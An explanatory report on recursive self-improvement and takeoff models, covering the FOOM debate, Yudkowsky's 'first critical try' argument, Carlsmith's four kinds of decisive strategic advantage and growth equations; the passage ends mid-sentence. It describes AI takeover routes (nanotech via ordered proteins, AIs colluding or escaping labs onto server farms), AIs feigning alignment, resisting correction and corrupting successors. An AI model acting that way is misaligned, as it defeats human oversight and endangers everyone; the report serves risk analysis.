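# Sudden and Gradual Routes to Self-Improving AI, and Which of Them Require Getting One AI Right the First Time

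## How AI can help to build better AI

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to make more capable AI systems. Building an AI system is largely intellectual work, such as writing the training code, choosing which experiments to run and designing the chips. An AI that does some of this well can make its successor arrive sooner. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives examples going back a decade. Researchers used AI in 2016 to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices. More recently, AI systems have helped write the code for new AI systems and have run experiments to improve them. The leading companies now talk about having AI do more and more of the work of designing its successor.

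Few people dispute that AI can help to build better AI, but they disagree about the consequences. On one view, a single laboratory could within weeks have a system far more capable than any other, and its makers would have to get it right the first time because nobody could correct it afterwards. On other views, the same improvements arrive over years or across thousands of firms, and the danger is different. Which of these happens depends largely on how AI contributes to its own improvement.

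### Good's argument and its hidden step

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea that AI could build better AI in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

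Good was hopeful about ultraintelligent machines, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Both the sudden and the gradual picture of the change go back to this paper. Good thought it fairly probable that, once engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, which makes the gap between the two look narrow. But Good also expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine was built, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines working in very close partnership.

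The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". Ord spells out the process that Good left implicit, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on, each better than the last at intellectual work, including designing AI. The premise guarantees that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how quickly. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, the second designs one that is 5 percent better than itself, the third manages 2.5 percent, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, yet none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. If the gains double at each step instead, the improvement accelerates without limit.

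*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Good's sentence as an example of treating the automation of AI research as enough to produce an explosion. In the paper's models, an explosion may not follow, either because new ideas become harder to find or because another input, such as computing power, limits progress. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes the same point in terms of money. Every large company puts profits into research, and none has taken over the world that way. In the essay's example, a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets spends $5 million on research and makes its process 3 percent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, which can pay for more research, but the firm needs over 16 years to earn back the first $5 million.

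Good's conclusion could still be true despite these objections, but that depends on whether each round of improvement yields enough to make the next round bigger or quicker.

### FOOM

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the sudden version its best-known name, "FOOM", which is a sound effect rather than an acronym. In a December 2008 blog post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he predicted that at some point there would be "a fast, local increase in capability", or "AI go FOOM". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" meant that one AI project would advance while the rest of the world stayed roughly where it was. The resulting system would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technologies that would take humans decades. His example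 was molecular nanotechnology, which the AI might start on by ordering custom proteins over the internet.

Yudkowsky argued that some programming tasks could let a sufficiently advanced AI improve itself. If it writes a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, it can install that algorithm in itself and then tackle the next problem, which may be another part of its own design, with a better mind. Writing a chess program would not help it in this way. Humans have never redesigned their own minds. Writing and science changed what people think about and how well they check it, but the brain's design has stayed the same since before agriculture. Yudkowsky concluded that a system able to rewrite its own thinking would probably either stall or improve very rapidly. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, stalls because it can speed itself up only once. Yudkowsky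 thought that a pace humans could comfortably follow was a very narrow target to hit by chance.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) calls self-improvement the biggest factor in a FOOM but "nowhere near being the only such factor". Humans shot ahead of chimpanzees without redesigning their own brains, which Yudkowsky takes as weak evidence that a few last changes to a mind can make an outsized difference. An AI that was improving slowly might also suddenly acquire a large amount of computing power. The term FOOM therefore refers to an outcome, which an AI could reach in more than one way.

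Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed the prediction with Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, to which Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed, and again in person in 2011. Hanson objected to the word "local" because he did not believe that one project, or even a small group of them, would outstrip everyone else. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) points out that Hanson has argued that AI could make the world economy double in a matter of months, although people often wrongly remember him as expecting AI to be slow.

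### Four things that "takeoff" runs together

"Takeoff" usually means the period when AI becomes dramatically more powerful and the world changes with it. Barnett collected about a dozen conflicting definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, and moderate if it lasts months or years. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts months or years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff by economic growth. World output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, which would still feel extremely fast to people living through it.

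The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that "slow" has come to mean "smooth", and argues that a smooth takeoff might well finish at an earlier date than a sharp one. If progress is smooth, people use AI at every stage to help build more AI, whereas a sharp jump probably means that nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end.

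Routes to self-improving AI can differ in speed, continuity, concentration and autonomy. Speed is how much calendar time the change takes. Continuity is whether capability rises along a curve that people could have extrapolated or goes up in jumps. CeSIA describes continuity as a measure of surprise, and notes that a fast takeoff can be continuous and a slow one discontinuous. Concentration, which CeSIA calls polarity, is whether one project pulls ahead or many advance together. Autonomy is how much of the work AI does without people. Barnett reports that the engineer Eric Drexler places self-improvement on a continuum, from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself with almost no outside help.

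Each of these can change while the others stay the same. In an imaginary laboratory, for example, engineers improve their AI a little every week. After five years, or about 260 small steps, it has gone from the level of an average programmer to well beyond the best, and no other laboratory has an AI close to that level.

- Let the engineers take the same small steps daily, and the whole climb takes under nine months. Only the speed has changed.
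- Keep the five years, but let nearly all the gain come in two weeks when a new training method happens to work. Now the progress is discontinuous.
- Put ten rival laboratories on the same curve, step for step, and the concentration is gone.
- Let the AI choose and carry out every change itself, at the old weekly pace because each test takes a week to run. The people have left, and the curve looks exactly as it did.

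Yudkowsky defined FOOM as fast and concentrated, which answers two of the four questions. His 2008 argument also suggests that progress will come in jumps and that the AI will do the improving itself, but neither is part of the definition. If people still write the research agenda at some company, or a benchmark curve looks smooth, that is evidence against the mechanism Yudkowsky had in mind, but only indirect evidence against fast, concentrated improvement.

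The dangers Ord sees in recursive self-improvement also depend on different dimensions, so a given route may bring some of these dangers without the rest. If progress is fast, capabilities may outpace safety research and public deliberation. Larger jumps between model releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A leader only a few months ahead of a rival could open a wide gap, which would make winner-take-all competition more likely. A single unaligned AI, one whose aims differ from what its makers intended, could deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it, and this is surely easier when people do less of the work.

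### Feedback loops, automation, acceleration, explosion

Cunningham and colleagues found that people use "recursive self-improvement" in several incompatible ways. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology since the first tools. Others reserve it for technology that has fully automated its own improvement. To avoid this ambiguity, they define four narrower terms.

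A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies arguably meet this weak condition, and AI has met it for a long time.

Automating research and development (R&D) is a stronger form of help. Cunningham and colleagues use "R&D automatability" to mean that AI can by itself make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. The term describes an ability, which a firm may leave unused. Regulation could keep people in the job, or firms could be slow to change how they work.

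Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training. A laboratory would qualify if its models improved faster every year with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, but not if the acceleration came from buying twice as many chips every year. People may still take part, as long as the acceleration does not depend on adding more of them. In these terms, Good's hidden step goes from research automation to self-sustaining acceleration.

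Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a rise of AI capabilities to infinity in finite time. This is stricter than ordinary usage. Ord, who also works with equations that reach infinity at a definite date, is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will actually happen. Modellers typically expect the equations to stop matching reality some time before then. Ord also shows that growth can outpace every exponential curve without ever reaching infinity, and it would be strange not to call such growth an explosion. From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" more loosely to mean AI progress that becomes very fast because AI is improving AI, and "singular growth" to mean growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

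Ord's broad usage of "recursive self-improvement" is the practical one. It covers any split of the work, from humans doing almost all of it to AI doing all of it. It includes both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds a new system from scratch, whether the gains grow explosively or taper off.

### The routes

Six routes to much more capable AI differ enough to need separate treatment.

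- In a software loop inside one laboratory, AI systems take over the research that makes AI software better, and each improved system speeds up the search for the next improvement.
- A sudden jump needs no loop at all: one change in design, or one large addition of computing power, carries a system far past its predecessors.
- Human researchers can stay in charge and work with steadily better AI tools, so that progress quickens while people go on choosing the problems and judging the results.
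- Loops also run through chips, factories and revenue, where AI helps to design and make better hardware, or earns the money that pays for more of it.
- A cycle can spread across many firms and many AI agents, each of which improves some part of what the others use, with no single system improving itself from end to end.
- Governments or companies can require waits between generations, for instance a pause whenever a new model reaches a set level of capability, so that the loop turns only as fast as the rules allow.

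## What it means to have to get one AI right the first time

All six routes could lead to AI far more capable than today's, but they may not all lead to one particular AI that has to be safe the first time anyone runs it. The worry about such an AI comes mainly from Yudkowsky. His *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work of every kind, to kill everyone. Item 3 is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Yudkowsky thinks nearly all the danger comes from this requirement. If people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world, he writes, they would know within a century which ideas worked.

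Yudkowsky sets a low standard for getting alignment right. He would accept an AI with imperfect values if it carried out some enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people.

### The argument of item 3

Item 3 is only a few sentences long, and it runs together four claims that a reader can accept or reject separately.

The opening claim is that some level of capability is dangerous. Yudkowsky defines that level by what a misaligned system could do at it. One of his example AIs can build molecular machinery and has permission to do so. Another gets onto the internet without permission and pays someone to mix the ingredients for such machinery, and a third can manipulate people as if they were machines. He also includes AIs that can't yet do anything so drastic, but can break into enough computers to build something smarter than themselves, or can improve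 themselves until they match the AIs in the other examples. So an AI may already be at the dangerous level before it can kill anyone, if nobody would stop it from gaining that ability.

Next, some system will be the first to operate at that level. This is nearly a truism if anyone builds such a system, so the substantive claim is Yudkowsky's belief that someone will, because powerful chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful projects held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

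The argument also depends on failure at that level being permanent. Yudkowsky returned to this in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA Mars lander designed to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, after six years of operation, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another. The mistake had disabled the system NASA needed to correct it. A misaligned AI that resisted correction would deliberately cause the same kind of failure.

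Finally, what people learn from weaker systems does not carry over well enough to stronger ones. Yudkowsky grants that people can learn a lot from AIs too weak to kill them. But developers train an AI by letting it act and rewarding or correcting what it did, and they cannot do this with actions that would kill them. They have to train it where mistakes are survivable and hope that the good behaviour holds elsewhere. Some problems may not show up in the survivable setting. For example, an AI must already be fairly capable to fool its programmers by deliberately looking more aligned than it is. Yudkowsky reasons that if this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will appear even later.

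Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put the same point in everyday terms in the online supplement to their 2025 book, in a passage that appears in the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose you are thinking of making a co-worker dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. He probably behaves well because the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so you learn little about what he would do with an army.

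### When a first try is worth worrying about

In 2024 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that the phrase "first critical try" means less than people often suppose. You make a critical try with respect to an assumption whenever you act on it and being wrong would be disastrous. When you sip from a new bottle of water, you assume that it contains no deadly poison, and if it does, you won't get to learn from your mistake. Nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly fine. Having to succeed the first time isn't unusual either, since anything you want never to happen must not happen the first time or any later time.

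Having to get one AI right the first time is frightening only if failure is reasonably likely, and some researchers have changed their minds about how likely it is. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports the change but argues that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved. Someone who shares Dalrymple's newer view can still believe that a critical try is coming and expect it to go well, though even a 5 percent chance of extinction is a large risk.

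Survival may not depend on skill even when there is a serious chance of disaster. Carlsmith imagines developers who are about to release an AI and cannot tell whether it is scheming, or pretending to be aligned so that it can gain power later. Releasing it would be a terrifying gamble, but their way of training AI may never produce schemers, in which case they would have been safe all along, whether or not they understood why.

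People also learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe. A 2025 proposal on Anthropic's alignment research blog would make this routine by having developers audit a model several times during training. Whenever they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discusses a failure outside the laboratory, which involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. The incident is evidence for both sides of the argument, because OpenAI survived the failure and could study it, but found that its training had only partly carried over. Pachocki calls generalization the fundamental challenge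 of alignment, and doubts that anyone will have a satisfactory theory of it soon without help from more powerful AI.

Much of the dispute over item 3 has been about whether Yudkowsky denies that people can learn about alignment before the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts that alignment has to work on that try, but accuses Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, which Christiano rejects. Yudkowsky replied in a 2026 essay that he never made the second claim, and that his argument doesn't depend on FOOM either. He argues that people have to learn enough before the first critical try, and he does not think they will.

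The remaining disagreement is about quantity, and spaceflight has examples for both sides. Carlsmith cites the Moon landing, which succeeded the first time, after engineers had worked through a series of lower-stakes trials that were similar enough to the real thing to make them confident. Yudkowsky cites the Mars Observer, which NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment on the ground and knew the relevant physics more or less exactly, but it lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapour leaked past a valve and built up during eleven months of weightless flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. Ground tests could not reproduce all those conditions. The two missions differed in how closely the earlier tests matched the real flight, so item 3 depends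 mostly on the premise that lessons carry over.

Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can test an AI on safe inputs, meaning situations in which it has no chance of taking over, and need it to behave on dangerous inputs, where it does have one. Leaps of this kind often succeed. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. But he lists five things that make the leap harder with advanced AI:

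- Developers may be unable to judge whether the AI behaved well even on a safe input, for instance when it takes thousands of complicated steps in a field they do not understand.
- They may see that it behaved badly and still not know how to make it behave well.
- They cannot create every situation they would like to test, such as a world in which somebody has really cured cancer.
- The AI may be working against the tests.
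- Nobody can yet read an AI's internal reasoning well enough to predict what it will do somewhere new.

Unlike a rocket, an AI may work against its tests. In a talk in September 2025, Carlsmith remarked that a nuclear plant may be hard to make safe but at least is not trying to be unsafe. But AI developers can do something NASA could not. They can quickly and cheaply put the same AI through a vast number of situations and see how its behaviour changes each time they alter its training. The AI also needs to be safe only in the dangerous situations it will meet. Carlsmith (2025) therefore argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that even an AI with alien motivations might follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

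It remains unsettled how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will apply to a dangerous one. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, the researcher Sam Marks accepts that each new level of capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, but expects that work with weaker AIs can lower that chance substantially. Marks complains that Yudkowsky often points out how such preparation could fail but seldom engages with the best reasons for thinking it will help. The complaint seems fair. Yudkowsky's examples show that careful people with good theories sometimes fail the first time, but they don't measure how different a dangerous AI will be from the ones people have tested. His critics have no such measure either. People also disagree about whether gradual progress would shrink the difference enough to defeat his argument.

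### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith ties the "dangerous level" to decisive strategic advantage, which an AI has if it could disempower all humans by trying. People are safe from takeover before any AI has this ability, and afterwards only if AIs choose not to take over. A developer who relies on an AI being too weak to do harm is also making a critical try, because the developer could be wrong about how weak it is. That mistake would be about capability rather than alignment.

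Item 3 reads most naturally as a claim about one AI. Carlsmith points out that a group of AIs could also have a decisive strategic advantage, and distinguishes four cases.

An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. In the *AGI Ruin* version of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, for example, an AI persuades an unsuspecting person to mix proteins it has ordered, and the mixture becomes a tiny factory for machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at once. Only this one AI has to try for the disaster to happen. Carlsmith thinks people can prevent such an advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each AI, and that they should aim never to let a single system gain one. This is harder if an AI can copy or improve itself very quickly, or starts out well ahead.

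What this requirement means depends on what counts as one AI. Carlsmith counts AIs as a single agent if they want the same outcome for the world and share a line of descent. A thousand copies of a model with a common goal are one agent, and a successor that the model trains to pursue that goal is part of the same agent. Two laboratories' AIs are separate agents even if their goals happen to match. Copies that each care only about their own fate are also separate agents.

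A group of AIs has a coordination advantage if they could take over together and are able to arrange it. Suppose one AI defends computer networks against AI hackers, another supervises AI assistants whose work no human can follow, and others run rival armies. None could take over alone, because the rest would stop it, but if they all joined forces, nobody would be left to stop them. A takeover would require every AI in the group to try, and to coordinate. Carlsmith thinks a coordination advantage is harder to avoid than a unilateral one, because the obvious way to restrain one powerful AI is to have other powerful AIs watch it. To avoid one, people could rely more on tools that are not agents, on technologies that favour the defender, or on human effort. They could also cut the channels AIs might use to conspire, which Carlsmith considers promising for AIs only somewhat smarter than people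 but difficult for much smarter ones.

Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. He expects that any sufficiently intelligent group of AIs could behave as a single agent, and that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and not with humanity. For example, an AI that designed nanotechnology could promise half the universe to the AI assigned to check its designs. Carlsmith in effect replies that AIs able to win by cooperating may still lack the means to arrange that cooperation. Which of them is right probably depends on how smart the AIs are.

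AIs have a short-term correlation advantage if humans would lose control once enough AIs sought power within a short period, even if the AIs hadn't agreed to do so. A war or a natural disaster could make seeking power more attractive to many AIs at once. One AI's rebellion could have the same effect, since others might join in the hope of sharing the spoils, or out of fear that their own chances would get worse if humans put the rebellion down. It is very unlikely that many AIs would act badly at the same instant, but more likely that they would do so within a longer period. Carlsmith thinks it would be even harder to keep AIs out of this position, because cutting communication between them would no longer be enough.

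With a long-term correlation advantage, the same thing can happen over a long period. An AI escapes from a laboratory in one country and copies itself onto server farms there. Six months later an unrelated AI, which may not know about the first, does the same in another country. If this goes on for long enough and people keep failing to contain the AIs or correct their behaviour, people eventually lose control, even if the AIs are fighting each other. Carlsmith considers this easier to avoid than the short-term kind, because people have six months to deal with one escape before the next. If they failed to avoid it, though, it would be more worrying, since a much looser pattern of misbehaviour would be enough.

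In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith compared this sort of outcome to the position of chimpanzees. Humans now hold most of the power, though no single human took over the world from chimpanzees and humans never agreed among themselves to do it. An audience member objected that people never rose up against the chimpanzees in a single event, and Carlsmith agreed that the analogy has many limits. The objection shows why "first try" fits this case poorly. There may be no day when somebody switches on the AI, or the set of AIs, that had to be right.

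### Five tests

The premises of item 3 and Carlsmith's four cases yield five questions to ask about any route to self-improving AI.

- Is there a threshold? A route has one if AI misbehaviour is survivable below some level of capability and may not be above it. The level need not be sharp. Carlsmith notes that any takeover attempt has some probability of success, so there may be a series of AIs with steadily better odds. An AI with only a 10 percent chance might try anyway, if it expected stronger AIs to replace it soon, and would then probably fail and give people a warning.
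- Does one system cross it? Item 3 requires only that some system is first. Whether that system could take over alone, or only as one of many, decides whether people have to get one AI right or a whole population of them.
- Is failure irreversible? Some failures of even a very powerful AI would be mild. The question is whether a severe one would leave anybody able to switch the AI off, retrain it or rebuild what it destroyed.
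- Do earlier lessons fail to carry over? They do if the systems that people could safely study differ from the decisive one in ways that matter to its behaviour.
- Is warning short? This means short compared with the time people need to respond.

Item 3 does not rest on a premise about warning. Yudkowsky treats the time limit as a separate difficulty, and thinks humanity would be in terrible trouble if it had unlimited time but only one try, or unlimited tries but a deadline. In one of his examples, France had plenty of time to prepare for a German attack but very little to correct its mistake. It began its Maginot Line of border forts in 1929, eleven years before the attack. Its commanders thought an army would need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to move troops there. The Germans came through too quickly for that.

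People face a critical try whenever there is a threshold past which a failure can't be reversed. If a single system crosses that threshold, they have to get that one AI right the first time. Their chance of failing depends mostly on whether lessons from earlier systems still apply to it. If they have little warning, they also have no chance to learn what they missed.

### FOOM as the standard case

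Two of the answers follow from defining FOOM as fast and local. If one project pulls far ahead while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was, only one system crosses the threshold, and its advantage is unilateral. The final AI may be a distant descendant of the one that began the process, but Carlsmith would count them as a single agent as long as each passed its goals on to the next. And if the self-improvement takes weeks or hours, there is little warning. Years of ordinary progress might come first, as they did for France, but people would have almost no time between noticing the rapid self-improvement and facing its result. Whether a software loop could run that fast is an empirical question.

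The other three answers need further argument. In FOOM, the decisive threshold in practice is the point at which an AI can improve itself very rapidly, which comes before it could take over. The AI is then days or weeks away from a decisive strategic advantage, and its makers may get no later chance to correct it, so they have to get it right while it still looks fairly harmless. Christiano disputes that there is any such point. He expects AIs to get gradually better at improving themselves, doing the work much as human researchers do now. If he is right, FOOM is less likely, but it would be no less dangerous if it happened.

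Failure is irreversible if a large enough lead in intelligence turns into power over the physical world. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Christiano mainly objects that, by the time any AI could overpower people with nanotechnology, slightly weaker AIs would already have transformed the world's research or killed people by more ordinary means. That is a good reason to doubt the scenario, but it doesn't apply to a true FOOM, in which the rest of the world has had no time to change. Christiano also agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping control if an incredibly powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm.

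The case that lessons would fail to carry over in a FOOM is strong but not conclusive. Item 15 of *AGI Ruin* argues that a rapid gain in capability could break many of the conditions that kept an AI aligned, all at about the same time. Yudkowsky's precedent is human evolution, in which natural selection shaped people to leave descendants. For tens of thousands of years their behaviour stayed roughly in line with that, but then technology advanced in a burst and people invented contraception. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a closer analogy to training AI, because breeders choose the traits they want. He suspects that humans bred carefully for friendliness would stay friendly well beyond the present range of human behaviour.

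FOOM makes the problem worse whichever analogy is better. Carlsmith would like developers to make an AI more capable while it still has no way to take over, study the new version, and only then give it access to the world. In a FOOM, the AI becomes more capable and gains the means to take over at almost the same time, so nobody has time to study the new version. If it gets there by building successors, the people who tested the original are relying on each AI in the chain to make the next one safe, without having examined any of the later ones.

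## What makes a feedback loop speed up or stall

A FOOM driven by self-improvement needs a feedback loop that keeps speeding up, but many loops slow down. Better AI can do more research, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each improvement takes more research than the last. The loop speeds up if research capacity grows faster than this difficulty, and otherwise slows down.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with a toy model. All the researchers are AIs, each writes one paper a month, and the papers make AI more efficient, so the same computers can run more AIs. If there is one AI at the start and two papers double its efficiency, there are two AIs after two months. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the third takes 18,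 the four AIs then running need four and a half months. AI keeps improving itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. Ideas still get harder to find, but each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before (2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125). However many doublings there are, they all fit within eight months, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite at that point. The dividing line between the two cases is where each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, so every doubling takes two months.

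### The growth equation

Economists and AI forecasters usually describe such a loop with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of how good AI is, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and k sets the timescale. The exponent r determines how strongly that speed depends on the current level of A. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one, which gives three regimes.

- If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles its speed, so each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 0, A rises in a straight line, and with r = 1/2 it grows as the square of time.
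- If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. An animal population grows like this while it has plenty of food.
- If r is above 1, every doubling is shorter than the last by the same factor. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and the result is singular growth.

### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones supplied the standard account of research in 1995, in a model of economic growth that had nothing to do with AI:

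dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

In this equation, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, measures crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's results and have to coordinate, so with λ = 0.5, a team four times as large works only twice as fast. The parameter β, which is above 0, measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises.

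With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress can't stay exponential. Jones explained the steady growth of real economies by adding that technology had allowed the population, and with it the research workforce, to grow exponentially.

AI changes the equation because it can supply the workforce. As Ord sets out, the amount of AI labour is L = CA, where C is the computing power available for research and A is the efficiency with which AI uses it. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

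dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the benefit of extra AI researchers, after accounting for crowding, outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.1 and each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the last, so the first three take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months. The first ten take about seven and a half years, and efficiency becomes infinite in the equation just before year 15. With β = 0.6, the exponent is 0.9 and the first three doublings take 12, 12.9 and 13.8 months. The tenth finishes after nearly 14 years, and efficiency never becomes infinite. Although only the first case reaches infinity, the two are just five months apart after three doublings.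 Ord warns that behaviour near such a borderline depends on very fine differences, while the available measurements of AI are rough and noisy.

The equation leaves out gains in the AIs' intelligence and the computing power needed for experiments. Ord calls the process an efficiency explosion or "labour explosion", because A counts how many AI workers the chips can run, not how clever they are. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. But leaving out experiments makes the equation overestimate progress when computing power is limited. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adds a parameter, α, for the weight of thinking relative to experiments. If the computing power for experiments is fixed, the loop accelerates if λ times α exceeds β. With α = 0.5, the accelerating case above stalls, because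 λ times α is 0.25 and β is 0.4.

Papers also use the letter r for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Forethought uses it for the ratio λ/β (with λ multiplied by α where experiments count). The ratio is the return to research, or the number of times AI efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The accelerating case above has an exponent of 1.1 and a ratio of 1.25, and the stalling case has an exponent of 0.9 and a ratio of 0.83. Both measures equal 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ widely at other values. An exponent of 2 means that each doubling takes half as long as the last, whereas a ratio of 2, with β = 0.4, means that each takes about three-quarters as long.

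### Adding up several loops

AI can affect its own development along many paths at once, and Cunningham and colleagues give a rule for combining them using elasticities. If one percent more of an input raises an output by half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5. The rule is to multiply the elasticities along every path by which greater efficiency leads to faster efficiency gains, then add up the products. If the total is above one, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If it is below one, growth slows unless outside inputs keep increasing.

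The baseline model has two loops. In the first, past discoveries affect how quickly researchers make new ones. This loop has a strength of 1 − β, or 0.6 in the accelerating case above. The second runs from efficiency to AI capabilities and back to research. Suppose one percent more efficiency yields one percent more capability, and one percent more capability speeds up research by half a percent. This loop then contributes 1 × 0.5, and the total is 1.1, the same as the exponent. But if one percent more efficiency yields only 0.7 percent more capability, the second loop drops to 0.35 and the total to 0.95, and progress no longer accelerates. Because the elasticities within a loop multiply, one low elasticity is enough to stall it even when the others are high.

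To apply the rule, we only need to know how strongly each step responds to the one before, not the exact equation for AI research. Those responses are hard to measure, but a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the total for AI research is still below one.

A total above one today may not stay above one. The paper predicts "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each account for half the computing cost, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total cost by 45 percent. A further tenfold improvement saves less than another 5 percent of the original cost, and no improvement in that process could cut the total by more than half. Progress then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Some parts of the work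 also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can at most double its efficiency. Progress could also stall for lack of human judgement, computing power for experiments or training data.

The feedback loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, such as optimising code against a clear measure of success. If those abilities improve much faster than others, AI research could speed up sharply while the rest of the economy changes much less.

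A simple sum is no longer enough when better AI earns revenue that buys more chips and data, because several quantities then drive one another's growth. The model instead uses a matrix of elasticities, which shows how strongly each quantity drives the growth of every other. Growth speeds up if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue (roughly, the combined strength of all the loops) exceeds one. Loops that would each stall on their own can meet this condition together.

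### Loops run in steps

Ord's August 2026 paper objects that the growth equations all treat improvement as continuous, whereas real feedback happens in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the room, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are so short that a continuous equation describes the howl well enough. But an AI company may take months or years over each step, because it has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help with the next one.

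Whether growth is continuous or happens in steps matters a great deal when it is very fast. The continuous equation dA/dt = A² takes A from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If A instead grows in steps, one per unit of time, with each step adding A², it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Hardly any growth in the real world looks like this, but A is still finite at every date. No formula for the size of the steps can make it infinite, because only finitely many steps happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

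The length of the steps is therefore decisive. Ord calls it the generation time, a term that he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Write Tₙ for the time that the nth trip round the loop takes, and ΔAₙ for the improvement it brings. Ord's theorem is that

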